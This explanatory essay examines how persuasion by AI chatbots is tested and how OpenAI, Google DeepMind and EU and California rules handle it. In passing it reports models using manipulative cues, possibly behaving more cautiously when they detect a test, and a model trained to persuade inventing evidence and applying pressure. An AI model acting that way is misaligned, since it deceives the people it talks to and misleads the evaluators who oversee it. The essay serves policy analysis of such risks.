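Simulated listeners avoid most of the costs of studies with people, but their results can mislead. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro both with people and with a chatbot playing a user who had a decision to make. In the simulated conversations, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether it was told to persuade the user or only to help. Yet the study with people found no evidence that it was more effective. A developer who ran only the simulations might have concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was the more dangerous persuader.

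The error can also go the other way, as Grok 4's low MakeMeSay score shows. Models may also detect that they are being tested. Grok 4.20's output mentioned being tested in 9% of the scenarios in xAI's audit, and xAI acknowledges that a model could detect a test without mentioning it. A model that behaved more cautiously for this reason would look safer than it is.

A depolarizing chatbot trained on simulated listeners may have learned what works on one particular model, and testing it on that same model would inflate its score. The developer should use listeners simulated with other companies' models and compare the results with a test on people at least once. If the simulated and human tests agree on how much more persuasive the tuned chatbot is than the untuned one, simulations are a reasonable way to screen later versions. Otherwise, the developer has to pay for human participants each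 time.

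## Persuasion in company safety frameworks and in law

In a safety framework, an AI company lists the dangerous abilities it looks for in its models and says what it will do if it finds them. Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily, and the European Union and California now expect the largest developers to publish one. A framework will make anyone test a depolarizing chatbot for dual use only if it covers persuasion and applies to people who tune an existing model, who often work outside the company that built it.

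### OpenAI's 2023 framework

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The company reasoned that strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as talking to voters one at a time, and that a model could supply it at almost no cost. It therefore defined each risk level by the kind of human persuasion a model could match.

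| Level | How persuasive the model is | What OpenAI could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Release it |
| Medium | Like a typical newspaper opinion piece, or a talk with a randomly chosen person | Release it |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Develop it further but not release it |
| Critical | Able to get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Neither release it nor develop it further |

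The last column gives the level that remains after safeguards. OpenAI thought a model rated High could "dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes" and called one rated Critical a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. It admitted that its thresholds were speculative.

The step from Medium to High is very large. People who change the mind of a whole country usually have a reputation, an organization and a large audience as well as good arguments, and a test of a model's words can't reproduce the first three. AI has beaten expert persuaders in text conversations, so it is above the typical person in the Medium definition, but it is still a long way from leading a national movement. A depolarizing chatbot that moved people a few points further than an ordinary model would almost certainly have stayed at Medium, and OpenAI could have released it.

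The 2023 framework had stricter testing requirements. OpenAI promised to evaluate fine-tuned versions of its models "designed for the particular misuse vector", without safeguards. For persuasion, this would have meant training a copy of the model to change minds and measuring how well it did, which is close to what we would want to know about a depolarizing chatbot. But Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety policies, says in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company ignored the part about fine-tuning.

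### The 2025 removal

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April 2025. It tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To become a tracked category, a capability has to create a risk that meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
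- **Severe:** a plausible scenario ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or for that cost, with the tools available in about 2021 and without frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm as soon as it happens, or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

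OpenAI also created a list of research categories for risks that don't meet the criteria but that it wants to study further. It moved nuclear and radiological threats to that list and dropped persuasion altogether.

OpenAI explains the exclusion in one paragraph, writing that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It doesn't go through the criteria one by one, but the sentence about them also mentions the definition of severe harm, so severity was probably at least part of the reason.

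OpenAI's announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what would replace its tracking of persuasion: the company's Model Spec (a description of how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI also said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are.

These measures can stop a customer who is misusing a hosted model, but not someone running another company's open-weight model. They don't set any level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI would have to add safeguards before a release. The Model Spec's ban on manipulating political views is also hard to apply to a depolarizing chatbot. Walter's chatbot openly set out to change political views with accurate arguments, and most definitions of manipulation wouldn't cover that. They wouldn't cover an equally honest partisan chatbot either,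 though the limits on campaigning might.

### Persuasion against the five criteria

Persuasion passes the plausibility test fairly easily. Suppose a country of 20 million people faces an epidemic, and someone redirects a trusted chatbot to argue against vaccination. If 2% of the population refuse the vaccine as a result, and refusing raises a person's risk of death by one percentage point, 4,000 more people die.

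That outcome would also count as severe, but only because the example assumes an enormous effect. If 2% of the population talk to the chatbot and one in twenty of those changes their decision, 20,000 people refuse the vaccine and 200 more die. That is terrible, but below OpenAI's threshold. Whether the harm from persuasion is severe depends heavily on how many people will listen, and the evidence so far suggests a propagandist would struggle to reach enough of them.

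The definition also counts only deaths, injuries and financial losses, so a chatbot that helped to swing an election without causing deaths, injuries or large financial losses would count as harmless. This excludes the most likely harm from a redirected depolarizing chatbot, which is that someone secretly chooses the direction in which it moves public opinion. OpenAI's 2023 framework had treated damage to elections as a reason to withhold a model, so the new definition largely excluded persuasion before anyone applied the other criteria.

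It is less clear whether persuasion meets OpenAI's measurability criterion, which requires a test that tracks the potential for severe harm. Researchers can measure how far a conversation moves people's opinions, and Google uses such a study when it decides whether a model is near its threshold. But a shift of a few points among paid participants is weak evidence of whether a model could change the outcome of an epidemic or an election, and nobody could ethically test the Critical level of OpenAI's 2023 framework by persuading people to act against their own interests.

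Whether the harm is net new depends on how one describes it. Governments ran mass propaganda long before 2021, but they couldn't hold a separate, well-informed conversation with each of a million people for very little money. OpenAI's criterion allows for this difference because it covers outcomes that were possible before but not at the same scale or cost. In 2023, OpenAI gave low cost as its reason for worrying about persuasion.

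The last criterion is the hardest for persuasion to meet. Changes of opinion often fade within weeks, and in the conspiracy experiments a second conversation more than reversed the effect of a misleading one. But some consequences last. The winner of an election stays in office for years, even though a voter can regret their choice within a month. In the vaccine example, a correction that arrives after the epidemic is too late to save anyone.

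OpenAI's conclusion is defensible for the models tested so far, mainly on severity and reversibility. But the company didn't judge its other categories by what current models could do. It tracks AI self-improvement because of a rapid acceleration that might happen later and might be impossible to undo. By that standard, persuasion should be judged by a model at the old Critical level, which could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Such a model would meet at least four of the criteria, with only measurability still in doubt. Persuasion would therefore have fitted in OpenAI's research categories, which include abilities that the company can't yet measure rigorously.

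### The argument over the change

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews AI companies' safety documents, objected to the removal for similar reasons. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he writes that the only technical justification he could find for the removal was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He traces this requirement to Meta, and OpenAI confirms in a footnote that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria. Mowshowitz grants that the requirement has a purpose, since a company can reasonably leave out harms that society can deal with after they begin.

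Mowshowitz objects that persuasion can remove the will to deal with the problems it causes. People who have been persuaded may not want the change undone, and may not believe that anything has gone wrong. A very persuasive model could convince people that it wasn't very persuasive. He thinks this problem would start well below the Critical level, and that a preparedness framework ought to track risks long before they become serious.

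The conspiracy experiments are some evidence against him at present levels of ability, because participants who had just been misled readily accepted a correction. Outside a study, though, people who have been won over to a cause would have to look for the other side's arguments, or at least agree to hear them.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), a Fortune report, collected other reactions. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that fights AI-manipulated content, called the downgrading a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, said the change ignored context, since persuasion could be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments. Her point is relevant to the definition of severe harm, because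 a total of deaths or dollars gives no extra weight to people who are easy to exploit.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models were approaching them. Only a few months earlier, OpenAI had rated its models Medium for persuasion, one level below the point where it would have had to withhold them. But the next level meant a model that could act as a country-wide change agent, which is so far beyond Medium that it's hard to believe OpenAI was about to reach it.

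A safety researcher at another organization, whom Goldman and Kahn don't name, defended the change. He thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service, because the risk is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than helping someone make a biological weapon. The risk is indeed more ambiguous, since almost everyone would want to stop a model from helping to make a pathogen, but people would disagree about whether a model that argues well for lower taxes is harmful or helpful.

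Stein-Perlman also thought the removal "seems right", but he drew a distinction that critics and defenders mostly overlooked. He was not very worried about models changing people's views, which OpenAI had concentrated on, but was somewhat worried about manipulation and deception. The 2023 framework had counted tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) as part of persuasion. The research categories keep some of this, since one covers models that deceive their overseers and another mentions social engineering as part of a longer attack, but neither is about misleading the public.

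If Stein-Perlman is right about which part of persuasion is worth tracking, an honest depolarizing chatbot has little to do with it. But training a model to persuade can also make it deceptive. When Wei and colleagues rewarded a model only for changing a simulated juror's mind, it began to invent evidence and apply pressure. A company that looks for deception but ignores persuasion could miss the training that produces both.

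Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, raised a different problem that matters more for depolarizing chatbots: the new framework no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models. This is largely true of models that OpenAI keeps on its own servers. If the company plans to release a model's weights, its testers should still consider fine-tuning under the framework, since outsiders could then fine-tune the model too. But these tests cover the tracked categories, which no longer include persuasion, so they would not cover a version fine-tuned to persuade.

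### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added it in a narrower form. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a critical capability level (CCL) for harmful manipulation on 22 September 2025. The CCL remains in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April 2026, but Google labels it exploratory and says it may change substantially.

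A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes conversations, and if severe harm could reasonably follow. A model that changes what people think but not what they do would not qualify, nor would one that changes both only occasionally. Google measures the added harm against a world without generative AI, so a tuned chatbot could still reach the threshold even if other chatbots are just as persuasive.

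Google considers the abilities of other chatbots later, when it decides whether to release a model that has reached the level. If other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. This is a sensible way to judge a single release, but if every company reasoned this way, each could cite the others' models to justify releasing its own, and chatbots in general could become more persuasive without any company having to stop.

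Google and OpenAI describe the harm from manipulation in similar ways, though they made opposite decisions about whether to track it. Google notes that the harm would develop relatively slowly and that society has ways to defend itself, which is much the same as saying that the harm is neither instantaneous nor irremediable. Under OpenAI's criteria, that is a reason not to track persuasion at all. Google uses it to decide how strictly to guard a manipulative model against theft, and recommends "Security Level 2+", a standard that includes background checks for staff with sensitive access and protection against well-funded criminal groups. It recommends the same level for models that reach its CBRN and cyber thresholds.

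Google's approach seems better because the company keeps measuring while it finds out how serious the risk is. It still leaves a gap below the threshold. Version 3.1 introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe, and Google has set these for CBRN threats and for models that might evade human control, but not for manipulation. A chatbot that could quietly shift opinion on a local planning dispute would fall well short of the CCL, and no lower level would require Google to act.

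Google also decides for itself whether a model has reached the threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, welcomes the new version but finds that it provides little outside accountability. Google says it may involve external parties as needed, but not when it would do so or what they would see. The review contrasts this with Anthropic's commitment to seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

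In 2025, Mowshowitz complained that safety frameworks at companies other than OpenAI left out persuasion. Several large companies' frameworks now cover it. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) includes harmful manipulation in its appendix on capability thresholds. xAI also tests for harmful manipulation, but only with a word game between models.

### OpenAI's second framework and the law behind it

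OpenAI brought the category back in a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). It published this framework on 28 May 2026 to show how it meets new legal requirements in California and the EU, and the Preparedness Framework remains in force beside it. The new framework covers four kinds of risk: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

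OpenAI defines tiers of model capability for each of the other three risks, but not for harmful manipulation. The company calls its approach exploratory and says it is still at an early stage of working out how to assess the risk. It argues that monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing beforehand.

This view has some merit. An influence operation needs accounts, an audience and a plan, and OpenAI's investigators can find signs of some of these in how customers use a model, which a test of the model before release can't reveal. But monitoring can't show whether a round of training has made the model better at changing minds. Without tiers, OpenAI also has no stated point at which a persuasive model would need stronger safeguards.

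The category comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and lists the same four risks for their developers to assess. Its definition of harmful manipulation includes using persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations. According to Goldman and Kahn, some members of the European Parliament had complained a few months earlier that a draft of the code made it voluntary to test whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy.

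California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, by contrast, covers catastrophes with causes such as a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Its threshold, which OpenAI's document repeats, is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. That is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's threshold of thousands of deaths, but persuasion still fits the Act's definition poorly because a slow change in public opinion isn't a single incident.

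European law has therefore led OpenAI to put harmful manipulation back on its list, but the company hasn't yet set a threshold for it. It is up to the European Commission to judge whether monitoring alone satisfies the Code.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have changed its position on persuasion since. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks company policy changes, recorded an update to the new framework's page in August 2026 that added a link to an article about a security incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same month, says the company will develop the Preparedness Framework further, but the plans concern monitoring, security and alignment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, applies the existing framework to a new model and rates the model Critical for cybersecurity.

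### A civic group releases a depolarizing model

To see how these rules would work together, suppose a civic group with a small grant downloads Llama-3.1-8B, the small open-weight model from the British experiments. The group collects 50,000 conversations in which people discussed politics with a chatbot and rated their opinions before and after. It fine-tunes the model to bring people closer to the middle, finds that the training works, and puts the new weights online for schools and town councils to use.

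The company frameworks don't apply to the group, because each is a developer's promise about its own models. A footnote in OpenAI's framework, which people might take as guidance, covers only models that OpenAI itself modifies. It says that models distilled, fine-tuned or compressed from one below the High threshold will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless there is reason to believe that their capabilities have increased significantly. Even if the group followed the same policy voluntarily, a large gain in persuasiveness wouldn't count, because the High thresholds concern biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement.

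EU law could in principle treat the group as the provider of a new model. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested doing this when someone modifies a model using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The group uses far less. If each conversation is 3,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and the group trains on the whole set three times, the model processes 450 million tokens, compared with about 15 trillion when Meta trained the original. Fine-tuning every parameter takes about as much computing power per token as the original training did, so the group uses roughly 0.003% of the original amount. Reinforcement learning would take more, because the model has to generate many conversations, but even a thousand times as much would be only 3%.

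The original model is also too small for the strictest EU rules. Under the AI Act as passed in 2024, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token, which gives about 7 × 10²³ for Llama-3.1-8B, or 7% of the threshold. If the group had started from Llama-3.1-405B, the original model would have exceeded the threshold, at about 3.6 × 10²⁵. Meta, as the developer, would then have had to assess harmful manipulation, subject to the Act's transition periods, but the group would still have been exempt. California's threshold is 10²⁶ calculations, which neither Llama model would reach.

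The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban has no size limit and also covers free and open models. A chatbot that argues honestly for compromise shouldn't violate it, but someone who redirected the chatbot to frighten people out of taking a medicine might. The ban applies to harmful uses and doesn't require the group to find out beforehand how easily someone else could misuse the model in this way.

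| Who | Rules that could apply | What would lead to a persuasion test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the original model | Its own framework, and the EU Code if it has signed and the model is large enough | Releasing a new or substantially stronger model of its own, if its framework covers persuasion |
| Civic group | EU duties for model providers, if it used over a third of the original computing power | In practice, nothing |
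| Council that runs the chatbot | EU ban on harmful manipulation | Nothing, unless the council asks for one |
| Someone who redirects it | The same ban, and perhaps election law | Nothing |

If the group had instead fine-tuned a model on OpenAI's service and let councils use it there, OpenAI's usage rules would apply to the group and to anyone who built on its chatbot. The company could close the account of anyone who turned the model into a campaign tool. OpenAI also treats deciding to open a model to fine-tuning as a reason for a new assessment, but that assessment would happen before the group began using the model and wouldn't measure persuasion.

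The legal exemption is probably right for this group. A small tuned model seems unlikely to persuade better than models anyone can already download, and a study large enough to rule out a gain of 2 points could cost more than the grant. If governments required such a study, they might mostly discourage small groups from publishing their work, without affecting propagandists. A town council about to recommend the chatbot to thousands of residents has a better reason to ask for a test, since its recommendation would give the chatbot an audience and a reputation for neutrality.

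### When a large company does the same

The same gap is harder to defend if a leading company trains its best model to reduce polarization. Post-training by leading companies has increased persuasiveness more than the reward model did in the British experiments, and such a company may have millions of users.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework wouldn't call for a persuasion test, for the reasons that apply to the footnote on fine-tuning. The company's newer governance framework might lead to one. For models covered by EU law, OpenAI says it will update its safety report if further post-training changes a model's capabilities enough to undermine the company's earlier judgment that the risks were acceptable. Training a model to change people's attitudes could do that. But OpenAI hasn't defined any tiers for manipulation, so its staff would have to decide without a threshold whether the change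 was large enough to require an update.

Google would be more likely to test such a model, because it has a threshold and an established way to measure how close a model is to it. It checks for important changes after each round of post-training, and may do so even for models that aren't at the frontier. But its general benchmarks could miss a gain in persuasiveness. Even if they show an improvement, Google repeats the full assessment only if it thinks the improvement could undermine its earlier verdict. Google can also release the weights of a model that has reached a CCL if it judges that the benefits of openness outweigh the risks, and anyone could then retrain the model.

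Both companies could close most of this gap by considering what a model was trained to do as well as its test scores. A developer always knows whether it has rewarded a model for changing people's opinions. If a framework called for a persuasion test whenever a model had been rewarded this way, the company wouldn't have to wait for a change in coding or reasoning benchmark scores. The rule would apply to very few models, and it would treat a chatbot trained to reduce polarization the same way as one trained to sell insurance.
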